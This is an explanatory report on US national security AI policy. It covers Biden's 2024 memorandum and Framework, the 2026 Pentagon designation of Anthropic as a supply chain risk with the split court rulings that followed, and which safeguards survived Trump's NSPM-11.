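# Lawfare on AI in US National Security and the 2024 National Security Memorandum

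## What did the 2024 memorandum require, and how did Lawfare's writers read it?

On October 24, 2024, President Joe Biden issued the first US national security memorandum on artificial intelligence (AI), a set of orders on how military and intelligence agencies should buy, use and restrain the technology. It is called NSM-25 because it was number 25 in its series. The same day, the White House published a companion document, the Framework, which listed the uses of AI that agencies had to avoid and the checks they had to make before adopting certain others. President Donald Trump replaced NSM-25 on June 5, 2026 with NSPM-11, a directive aimed at faster adoption, as the privacy group EPIC reported in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

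Lawfare is an online publication on national security law. The Lawfare Institute publishes it in cooperation with the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington. Professors, lawyers, law students and company staff write for it and appear on its podcasts. They often disagree, so each view belongs to the person who gave it, not to Lawfare.

### The gap in the civilian rules

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to the heads of departments and agencies. It binds them, but Congress does not vote on it and a later president can withdraw it. NSM-25 also ended with a standard disclaimer that nobody could go to court to enforce it.

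The memorandum originated in Section 4.8 of Executive Order 14110, Biden's broad order on AI safety of October 30, 2023. That section told White House national security officials to draft a memorandum on adopting AI for national security and on adversaries' possible uses of it, as the law firm Covington explained in *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). For the rest of the government, the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, which required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, keep yearly inventories of their AI and manage its risks. These rules did not cover AI in national security systems, which are government information systems used for intelligence, military or similarly sensitive work. The law firm Mintz noted this exemption in *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*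 (2024), and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) complained that the exceptions for national security and law enforcement badly weakened M-24-10.

NSM-25 and the Framework closed the gap on paper. From then on, every federal use of AI fell under either M-24-10 or the Framework.

### What Biden ordered

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to use powerful AI for national security, with safeguards; and to build a stable international system for governing AI. It also assigned dozens of tasks with deadlines, on subjects as varied as visas for AI researchers, electricity for data centers and the protection of American companies from foreign spies.

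Biden gave the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, 30 days to form a working group on procurement. The group had 210 days to recommend changes to the federal purchasing rules. It had to recommend ways to speed up buying, help companies without experienced contracting teams compete, let agencies share AI systems, and measure a system's safety, security and trustworthiness objectively. The council in charge of the purchasing rules then had to consider amending them, but it did not have to make any changes.

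Biden made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers. Within 180 days the Institute was to try to test at least two frontier models (general-purpose systems near the best performance available) before their release. Testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious acts autonomously. The National Security Agency would run classified tests for cyber threats, and the Department of Energy would test for nuclear and radiological ones. The Institute's testing was voluntary for companies.

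Each agency also needed a chief AI officer and a governance board of senior officials, and had to send the president's national security adviser a yearly inventory of its high-impact AI uses. A classified annex covered other sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

These orders push agencies to adopt AI quickly but check it carefully. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, argued that the two aims support each other, because officials who doubt a tool's safety are slow to try it. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that staff avoid new tools when they fear breaking rules they have never heard of, and that a clear list of banned and permitted uses removes some of that fear.

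### How the Framework sorted uses of AI

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) categorized AI by how it was used rather than by the underlying technology. One office could use a model to summarize press reports without special checks, while another might need a full risk assessment to use the same model for a different purpose. Autonomous weapons stayed under a separate Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

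The rules barred agencies from using AI for nine purposes. These included profiling, targeting or tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer, and unlawfully disadvantaging people for traits such as race, sex or religion. Agencies also could not use AI to infer a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, or to deduce religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone, such as a face scan.

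Other bans limited how far officials could rely on AI. AI could not make the final decision on a person's immigration status. It could not estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. Agencies could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned the reader. A human had to stay "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

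High-impact uses were lawful but needed extra checks. A use counted as high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, rights or safety. The Framework presumed that seven kinds of activity were high-impact, including real-time biometric tracking for military or police action, labeling someone a suspected terrorist, work on sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and malicious software that rewrites or spreads itself without human oversight. Some activities appeared on both the prohibited and high-impact lists, differing by degree. For instance, an AI system could not decide an asylum claim, but it could significantly influence the decision if the agency made the required checks.

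AI that affected federal staff formed a third category. Its threshold was lower, because the output had only to be a "significant" basis for a decision on matters such as hiring, promotion, dismissal or a medical diagnosis. Agencies had to meet all the requirements for high-impact uses, consult the workforce and, as appropriate, obtain consent. They also had to tell people when AI had informed a decision against them and, where practicable, offer a human review.

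### A suspected-terrorist tool, from category to waiver

Suppose an intelligence agency wants software that combines travel, phone and bank records and scores how likely a person is to be a terrorist. Analysts would use the score when deciding whom to put on a watchlist.

If the software is part of a national security system, the Framework applies, and the agency first checks the nine bans. A tool that scored people only on which protests they attended would break the ban on targeting people solely for exercising their rights, but one that also scored their phone contacts might not. In Just Security's collection of expert reactions, *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the ACLU objected to the word "solely," arguing that agencies can nearly always point to some other reason.

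The bans do not cover the tool, but it is presumed to be high-impact because it significantly influences whether the government classifies someone as a suspected terrorist. The agency must then write a risk and impact assessment that states the tool's purpose, shows that AI suits the task better than the alternatives, lists the ways the tool could fail, and judges the quality of the data behind it. If a vendor will not share its training data, the agency must get a sufficient description of the data. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency should not use the tool.

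The agency must then test the tool under realistic conditions and check whether it makes more errors for some demographic groups than for others. Someone outside the development team must evaluate it "to the extent practicable"; that reviewer may be the agency's own chief AI officer. Analysts need training in the tool's limits and the human tendency to trust a computer's answer too readily. A named chain of people must answer for the decisions. Once the tool is running, the agency has to monitor it, review it periodically and enter it in the yearly inventory.

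The chief AI officer can waive one or more of these checks for a specific tool, after consulting the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials. The officer must find in writing that the check would itself increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", or would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. A waiver lasts up to a year and is renewable. The officer cannot delegate the power and must report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Each department must publish a yearly count of its waivers, and civil liberties and privacy officers must explain the scope of each waiver and the reasons for it in their annual reports, as far as they can while protecting intelligence sources and methods. No waiver can lift a ban, as Liang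 noted in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (2024).

### The explainer and the ACLU's objection

On November 22, 2024, Lawfare published *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*, a section-by-section guide to NSM-25 by Janneke Parrish, Megan Thomas and Omid Ghaffari-Tabrizi. Parrish is a labor organizer who was then studying technology law, and Thomas was a law student at Georgetown. Ghaffari-Tabrizi headed federal civilian policy at Google, which sells technology to the government, but the article mostly summarizes the memorandum and rarely argues for a position.

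Their sharpest observation is that Biden defined "AI safety" and "AI security" but not "AI trustworthiness", and they conclude that each agency had leeway to set its own minimum standard. The text does omit the definition, which also put the procurement group in the odd position of having to find objective measures for a quality that nobody had defined. But agencies had less leeway than the writers suggest, because the Framework required at least testing, data checks, training and monitoring for high-impact uses, whatever an agency took the word to mean.

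Parrish and colleagues' summary is less precise than the documents in two places. Biden wrote only that shared, general-purpose systems "may" serve many functions better, but the summary says the government must end its use of single-purpose tools. A waiver excuses an agency from a check, but the summary describes waivers as a way to justify high-risk AI.

The explainer also reports the ACLU's objection that NSM-25 left national security agencies to "police themselves". Toomey made the case at more length, arguing that agencies would decide in secret how to reduce the risks of systems that help choose whom to search, watch or strike. Toomey also objected that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programs, and that people harmed by an AI system would get neither notice nor a remedy.

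The Framework partly addressed this concern. Each agency had to appoint oversight officials who reported directly to its head or deputy head. Those officials had to write a report at least once a year and make it public as far as secrecy allowed. Staff could raise concerns under updated whistleblower procedures. Privacy officers had to describe every waiver and its justification in reports that a 2007 law already required them to submit, including to Congress. Patel doubted that much would come of this, because the public versions of such reports had often contained little detail.

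The ACLU was largely right about who would review agencies' use of AI, since almost every reviewer in the Framework worked for the agency under review or for the White House. But its press release understated the policy's protections by saying that it imposed "few substantive safeguards", because the policy barred agencies from using a tool that failed its tests. Toomey's point about notice is stronger than it first appears, because the drafters gave such a protection to federal employees. An analyst who lost access to classified information partly because of an AI system was to be told, as far as the law allowed, but the Framework promised no similar notice to a traveler whom the same system helped place on a watchlist.

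### Gavoor's reading, one day after release

Aram Gavoor, an associate dean at George Washington University Law School, gave a more opinionated account on a Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Gavoor and Patja's *Aram Gavoor on the Biden Administration's AI National Security Memo* (2024). Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, interviewed him on October 25, and Lawfare released the episode three days later. Gavoor had heard Sullivan present the memorandum the day before the interview and had read the documents once. The transcript is machine-made and the conversation was quick, so some details need correcting. Gavoor dated M-24-10 to April 26, about a month too late. He also understood the classified document to concern export controls, but the public text mentions only adversaries' use of AI and other sensitive issues.

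Gavoor split the Framework's bans into two kinds. Some were "tautological", such as the ban on using AI to unlawfully suppress speech, which agencies may not do by any means. Others were "pure policy calls", such as the limits on reading emotions and on inferring religion or sexuality from biometrics. If a president repealed the bans, the Constitution would still forbid the conduct covered by the tautological ones, but the limits that were policy calls might vanish altogether. Gavoor added that domestic civil rights law has historically constrained the government far less when it acts abroad, where much military and intelligence work takes place.

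The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the "primary" contact for AI companies, though agencies could still test any system they were thinking of buying. Frazier, who described the Institute as the "singular" contact, wondered whether other agencies would accept a newcomer in that role. Gavoor asked whether the Institute was a regulator without a statute, at a time when the Supreme Court had grown skeptical of agencies acting without clear authority from Congress. "Regulator" overstates the role, since the Institute could not compel anyone to do anything. But the lack of a statute was a real weakness, because an office that rests on executive orders can disappear if they are revoked. By December 2024, Liang reported, committees in both houses of Congress had approved bills to give the Institute a basis in law.

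Less than two weeks before the election, Frazier asked whether NSM-25 would prove another NSC-68, the 1950 paper that shaped US Cold War strategy, or merely a gesture. Gavoor predicted that much of the policy would "undoubtedly" survive because most of it was uncontroversial, including keeping America's lead, using AI in government, and protecting trade secrets. Easier visas for AI talent could win bipartisan support. Gavoor saw the civil rights provisions as the main point of political conflict and thought Kamala Harris might strengthen them if elected. The Republican platform promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, on which the memorandum rested, so a Trump victory put the memorandum at some risk. The Institute might survive or be abolished on the first day, and Gavoor told listeners to watch the new president's first two weeks for rescissions.

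The deadline created another risk, which Gavoor did not discuss. Agencies had 180 days, until April 22, 2025, to start applying the minimum checks to high-impact AI, and that date fell three months into the next presidency.

Gavoor called procurement the memorandum's "sleeper", meaning that it mattered more than people noticed. The government had led the development of nuclear physics, rocketry and stealth aircraft, but private companies had built frontier AI on their own, and the government now had to buy it from them. Existing purchasing rules favor competition and thoroughness. Gavoor argued that faster buying sacrifices some of both and makes it more likely that a few large vendors lock in the business. The working group's instructions included simplifying processes and widening competition, which partly addressed that concern, but the push for agencies to share the same systems could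 favor the largest sellers. Gavoor may also have expected too much of what was formally an order to write recommendations. CSIS observed that agencies had long known that purchasing was a barrier to AI and had struggled to reform it.

Gavoor also suspected that the drafters wrote some of the restraints with AI vendors in mind. Employees at some Silicon Valley companies had balked at helping the government with certain uses, and public limits on agencies' use of AI might make those companies less hesitant to take the work.

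## Can the Pentagon adopt AI on whatever terms it chooses?

Gavoor thought that public limits on the government's use of AI might make reluctant companies more willing to sell to it. Fifteen months later the Pentagon took the opposite approach and told companies to drop their own limits. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop two of its limits. Nobody disputes that the Pentagon had the right to buy from someone else. Instead it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. This is a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it lets the government exclude the supplier from certain contracts. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the declaration was legal.

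### The order to adopt

On December 9, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a generative AI platform for the military, initially running on Google's Gemini. Service members, civilian staff and contractors could use it for research and drafting, including with sensitive but unclassified information. Hegseth told them to start immediately and to keep AI "in your battle rhythm every single day", as Arroyo reported for Lawfare in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (2025).

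A month later, on January 9, 2026, Hegseth signed *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a strategy for an "AI-first" military. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made a vendor's ability to meet that deadline a primary criterion for buying. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", or of models not behaving as people intend. The 2024 Framework, with its checks on high-impact uses, was still in force, but he did not mention it.

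The strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth's list of "blockers" included testing, certification, contracting rules and the security approvals software needs to run on military networks. He did not ask the board for the written reasons and prompt reports that the Framework required for waivers. The board can waive the department's own testing rules, though presumably not a president's order.

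Hegseth also redefined "responsible AI." Instead of the Framework's tests and named officials, he asked for models without ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. To prevent such policies from limiting military use, he gave officials 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to add an "any lawful use" clause to every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause lets the Pentagon use a company's AI for any legal purpose, regardless of the company's own policy.

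### From contract talks to a ban

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. These undisputed facts come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce either limit and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

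In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national defense needs. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

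The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with the company. The formal determination followed on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him draft contract language and wrote that they were "very close".

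Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed cases in two courts on March 9. It sued in California over Section 3252 of the military procurement code. It petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, over the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, because Congress gave that court sole authority to review orders under that act.

Michael made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo. He wrote that by insisting on terms stricter than the law, Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He described a risk that grew in stages as Anthropic insisted on its terms, then claimed a role in approving operations, then attacked the Pentagon in the press, and finally its leaders questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. News reports in the court record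 identify the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

On the approval role, Michael later cited a meeting at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander has good reason to object to that. The Maduro episode is weaker evidence of such a role, because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

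### The Lawfare prediction

On March 2, a day before the formal determination, Michael Endrias and Alan Rozenshtein published *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (2026) in Lawfare. Endrias was a law student at Howard University. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and Lawfare's research director, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit (docket in Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). They assumed that the designation rested on Section 3252 because Hegseth had acted immediately, alone and without notice.

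Congress defined a supply chain risk in that section as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. Hegseth applied the label to an American company over restrictions that the Pentagon had known about when it signed the contract. Endrias and Rozenshtein argued that Congress was describing covert attacks, such as a hidden back door, and that the Senate committee behind the law had worried about foreign suppliers. They also saw the lack of any right to notice as evidence that Congress had foreign adversaries in mind, because those adversaries have weaker claims to due process than American companies do. They knew of only one earlier public use of either law, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

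Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, make written findings and notify Congress. Hegseth made the announcement three days after the meeting with Amodei, which left little time for these steps. Endrias and Rozenshtein gave this point little weight because the Pentagon could probably correct its paperwork afterward.

Endrias and Rozenshtein thought the findings would be harder to defend. The secretary must find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security, yet Hegseth planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, and US forces reportedly used it in strikes on Iran hours after Trump's ban. Days earlier, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's cooperation on the theory that the military could not do without Claude. The secretary must also find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the Pentagon could have let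 the contract lapse and hired a competitor. Endrias and Rozenshtein conceded that a vendor with power to restrict uses during an operation creates a single point of failure, but they denied that this is what Congress meant by sabotage or subversion.

The ban on commercial activity went furthest beyond the text of Section 3252. That section lets the Pentagon exclude a company from its own purchases for sensitive systems and tell contractors not to use the company as a subcontractor on those systems. Hegseth had forbidden contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power, are major Pentagon contractors.

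The remaining obstacle was that Congress had barred courts from reviewing these decisions when the Pentagon limits disclosure of its reasons. Endrias and Rozenshtein answered that constitutional claims would survive the bar, and that Hegseth had already made the reasons public. Hegseth's post accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", and Trump's called it a "radical left, woke company". Both posts would help Anthropic argue that national security was a pretext for punishment.

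### Two courts, two answers

The prediction held up well in California. On March 26, Lin blocked the government's actions, and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Lin held that Section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not openly stated contract positions. The Pentagon had asserted that no less intrusive measures were available, but its records contained no discussion of any. Its lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the ban on commercial activity. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a hearing before punishing it.

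By then the government had changed its account of the danger. Michael had first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, the government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same thing, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before using it.

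Lin criticized the procedure more harshly than Endrias and Rozenshtein had. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract. Lin set the designation aside rather than sending it back to be fixed. Lin thought Anthropic had barely argued its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and that claim failed.

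In the Washington case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, citing the "active military conflict". On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The decision depended in large part on a difference in wording. Section 3252 covers threats from "an adversary", while the 2018 act covers threats from "any person" and replaces "subvert" with "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On that reading, a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a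 new version, and the judges thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old ones. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252.

On the other points, they readily accepted arguments that Lin had rejected. In their view, Hegseth could make a "clean break" without studying every possible use of Claude by every contractor, and any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic had later seen the evidence, replied and lost.

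The courts' real disagreement is over free speech. Katsas and Rao found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Michael's memo supports both sides, since it lists the contract terms first and the press campaign later. The government could also point out that Anthropic had advocated AI safety for years without being penalized for it. But Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the dispute became public, although the same restrictions had been in place for two years. The timing makes retaliation the more convincing explanation, at least for the speed and reach of the February announcements.

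Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the 2018 act as aimed at deliberate, deceptive subversion, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier made a related criticism in Lawfare in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words about the threat supported a different reading. CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, fears that the Pentagon can now use the act to coerce suppliers. The majority's definition is indeed hard to limit, because every software company controls how its product works and many licenses forbid some uses.

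Endrias and Rozenshtein were therefore right about the law they analyzed, but wrong to expect a show of force that "will not stick". Hegseth had a second statute, the 2018 act, and the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its supply chain. They had mentioned that act only as a slower route with 30 days' notice, and had described its history as just as focused on foreign threats as that of the first law. Henderson agreed with them about the act's purpose, but the majority did not.

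On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Lawfare, November 20, 2026), Morse expected the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive.

### Should contracts set the limits?

Neither court had to decide who should set limits on military AI. Hegseth said the choice belongs to the president and the public, not to "unelected tech executives". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued this in a more measured way in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). Thayer agreed with Lin that the government cannot end judicial review by invoking "national security", and that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business. But Thayer thought Lin gave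 too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but he argued for contractual limits on the grounds that a developer knows best how its model fails. This argument works well for autonomous weapons, where reliability is largely a technical question and the seller has most of the test results. It works less well for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it objected mainly that the law had fallen behind the technology, and a software company has no special authority to decide what the law should be.

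Contracts are also a weak way to enforce a limit. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, so its two restrictions depended on the Pentagon's good faith. The limits change with the supplier, too. The day after the ban, OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work, with red lines against mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Endrias and Rozenshtein noted that the published wording might amount to little more than "all lawful use", because it tied the restrictions to laws and Pentagon policies that the government can change.

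The "any lawful use" clause has the same weakness. It leaves the law as the only outside limit, but in January 2026 much of the restraint on military AI came from executive policy, such as the Framework and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Trump replaced the Framework within five months and added new rules for vendors. A lasting ban on AI-driven mass surveillance would have to come from Congress, which can bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers. The main advantage of contracts is speed, since a company and an agency can agree on a limit in weeks, while Congress may take years or never act.

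That advantage depends on the company being free to refuse. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the ruling stands, a supplier that insists on a limit risks more than the contract under discussion, because the Pentagon can also order its other contractors to remove the supplier's products from their military work.

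## Which of the 2024 safeguards survived their replacement in 2026?

On June 5, 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", including the Framework, in one sentence of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). New governance rules were not due for another 90 days. Agencies must still follow the broad principles of using AI lawfully, testing it and holding commanders responsible for it. Most of the specific bans, checks and reports disappeared from the president's orders, although a few have counterparts in statutes or Pentagon policy.

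Trump did not define "associated guidance". The phrase covers the Framework, but it may not cancel the procedures that agencies wrote to carry the Framework out. He told agencies to revise their policies after the new rules came out, so some agencies may still be following the old ones.

### What Trump ordered

NSPM-11 has four pillars. Under adoption, agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". Under adaptation, they should draw on commercial and open-source AI from varied suppliers, and customize or build their own systems where commercial products are unsuitable. Under assurance, their AI must be reliable, robust, steerable (people can shape its behavior toward set objectives) and controllable (people can monitor and correct it). Under accountability, agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out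 "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

The assurance pillar also responds to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the four pillars. An agency can end a contract "for default", which treats the company as in breach, or "for convenience", which requires no breach.

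Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less definite. None of the pillars requires suppliers to accept any lawful use, and a company that forbids some uses but cannot block them, as Anthropic could not, arguably lacks the capability to "prevent use". An agency could reply that a contractual right to object is enough. The agency would decide first, and NSPM-11 does not specify how many incidents make a pattern or offer the company a hearing.

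### The two sets of rules compared

| Safeguard | 2024 rules | NSPM-11 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine bans | Bans on censorship, ideological bias and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance | Mostly dropped |
| High-impact checks | Risk assessment, realistic tests, comparison of errors across groups, training, monitoring | General duty to test for security and function | Weakened; details left to later guidance |
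| Inventories | Yearly list of high-impact uses | Unspecified "reporting requirements" to follow | Left to later guidance |
| Waivers | Excused an agency from a check | Excuse an agency from ending a contract | Dropped in their old form |
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Human "in the loop" | No mention | Dropped; a narrower statement remains in statute |
| Civil liberties | Oversight officials and public reports | General duty to respect rights | Weakened |
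| Procurement | Recommendations for faster, more open buying | Orders to update buying processes | Kept and strengthened |
| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary tests by a civilian institute | Test methods from the Pentagon and intelligence agencies | Civilian role dropped; methods left to later guidance |

An agency that uses software to score how likely a person is to be a terrorist must still test that the software is secure and reliable. But the president no longer requires the agency to compare error rates across demographic groups, weigh the tool's benefits against its risks, or bring in an evaluator from outside the development team. The tool could meet NSPM-11's general standards and still wrongly flag members of one group far more often than members of other groups.

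Some of those checks could return. Trump gave the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets rules for those systems, 90 days to issue a governance policy that should match the civilian rules in memorandum M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10 in 2025, kept a high-impact category with tests and impact assessments. A close match would therefore restore much of what the Framework required, though the qualifier lets the drafters restore very little.

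Much as Gavoor expected, the 2024 bans that restated existing law still bind agencies through that law, but NSPM-11 omits the two limits Gavoor called policy choices, on using AI to read emotions and to draw inferences from biometrics. It also omits the rules against using AI to estimate civilian casualties without rigorous testing and against letting AI make the final decision on immigration status.

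Waivers once excused an agency from a safety check, but they now let an agency head keep a disfavored company when national security requires its services. A waiver still lasts up to a year, but the agency head has 30 days instead of three to report it to the White House, and NSPM-11 does not require a published yearly count of waivers.

Congress preserved part of the nuclear safeguard in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which declared that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This is a statement of policy rather than an enforceable ban, and it is narrower than the Framework, which also covered the actions that inform a president's decision.

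*Speed Over Caution* (2026), a staff article in Small Wars Journal, ranks the bans on censorship, bias and unauthorized surveillance among the clearest civil liberties commitments in any US AI policy, but notes that no dedicated oversight body or reporting requirement backs them. A ban on unlawful surveillance also adds little to existing law, and it does not address Amodei's concern about surveillance that the law allows.

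EPIC also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", while many constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens in the United States. A memorandum cannot take those rights away, and Trump ordered agencies to apply this one consistently with the law. The wording could still affect whose interests officials consider when the law leaves them a choice. EPIC's broader complaint, that NSPM-11 has no framework for protecting rights, was correct when the group made it on June 9. The governance policy could provide that framework, but Trump withdrew the old protections without waiting for it.

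### What the deadlines produced

Two sets of deadlines have passed. By September 3, 2026, officials were due to complete the governance policy, a classified annex, a plan for computing facilities and an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Tasks due by October 3 included creating faster procurement processes and standard methods for testing AI.

No revised Directive 3000.09 had appeared in news coverage by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but that would break with its practice in 2023, when it announced the new version in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* and presented the update as evidence of its commitment to transparency.

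The 2023 version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive remains the policy until the Pentagon replaces it. According to an article in Lawfare, it mostly clarified the 2012 original. It also created a working group on autonomous weapons, Emmons reported in Lawfare (*Defense Department Updates Autonomous Weapons Systems Directive*, 2023).

Descriptions of the directive often overstate its protection. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", and Small Wars Journal's staff expected the update to retain "human-in-the-loop requirements" for lethal systems. The directive requires human judgment over the use of force, but US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets on their own, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points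 out. A separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A revision could therefore keep the phrase "human judgment" and still change a great deal, for example by altering which weapons need senior approval.

It could also change which systems count as weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking the steps from finding a target to striking it should be treated as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) favors a more modest update. Trump also ordered a yearly review of the directive, which CSIS describes as its first fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews should help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give each defense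 secretary a regular opportunity to loosen the rules.

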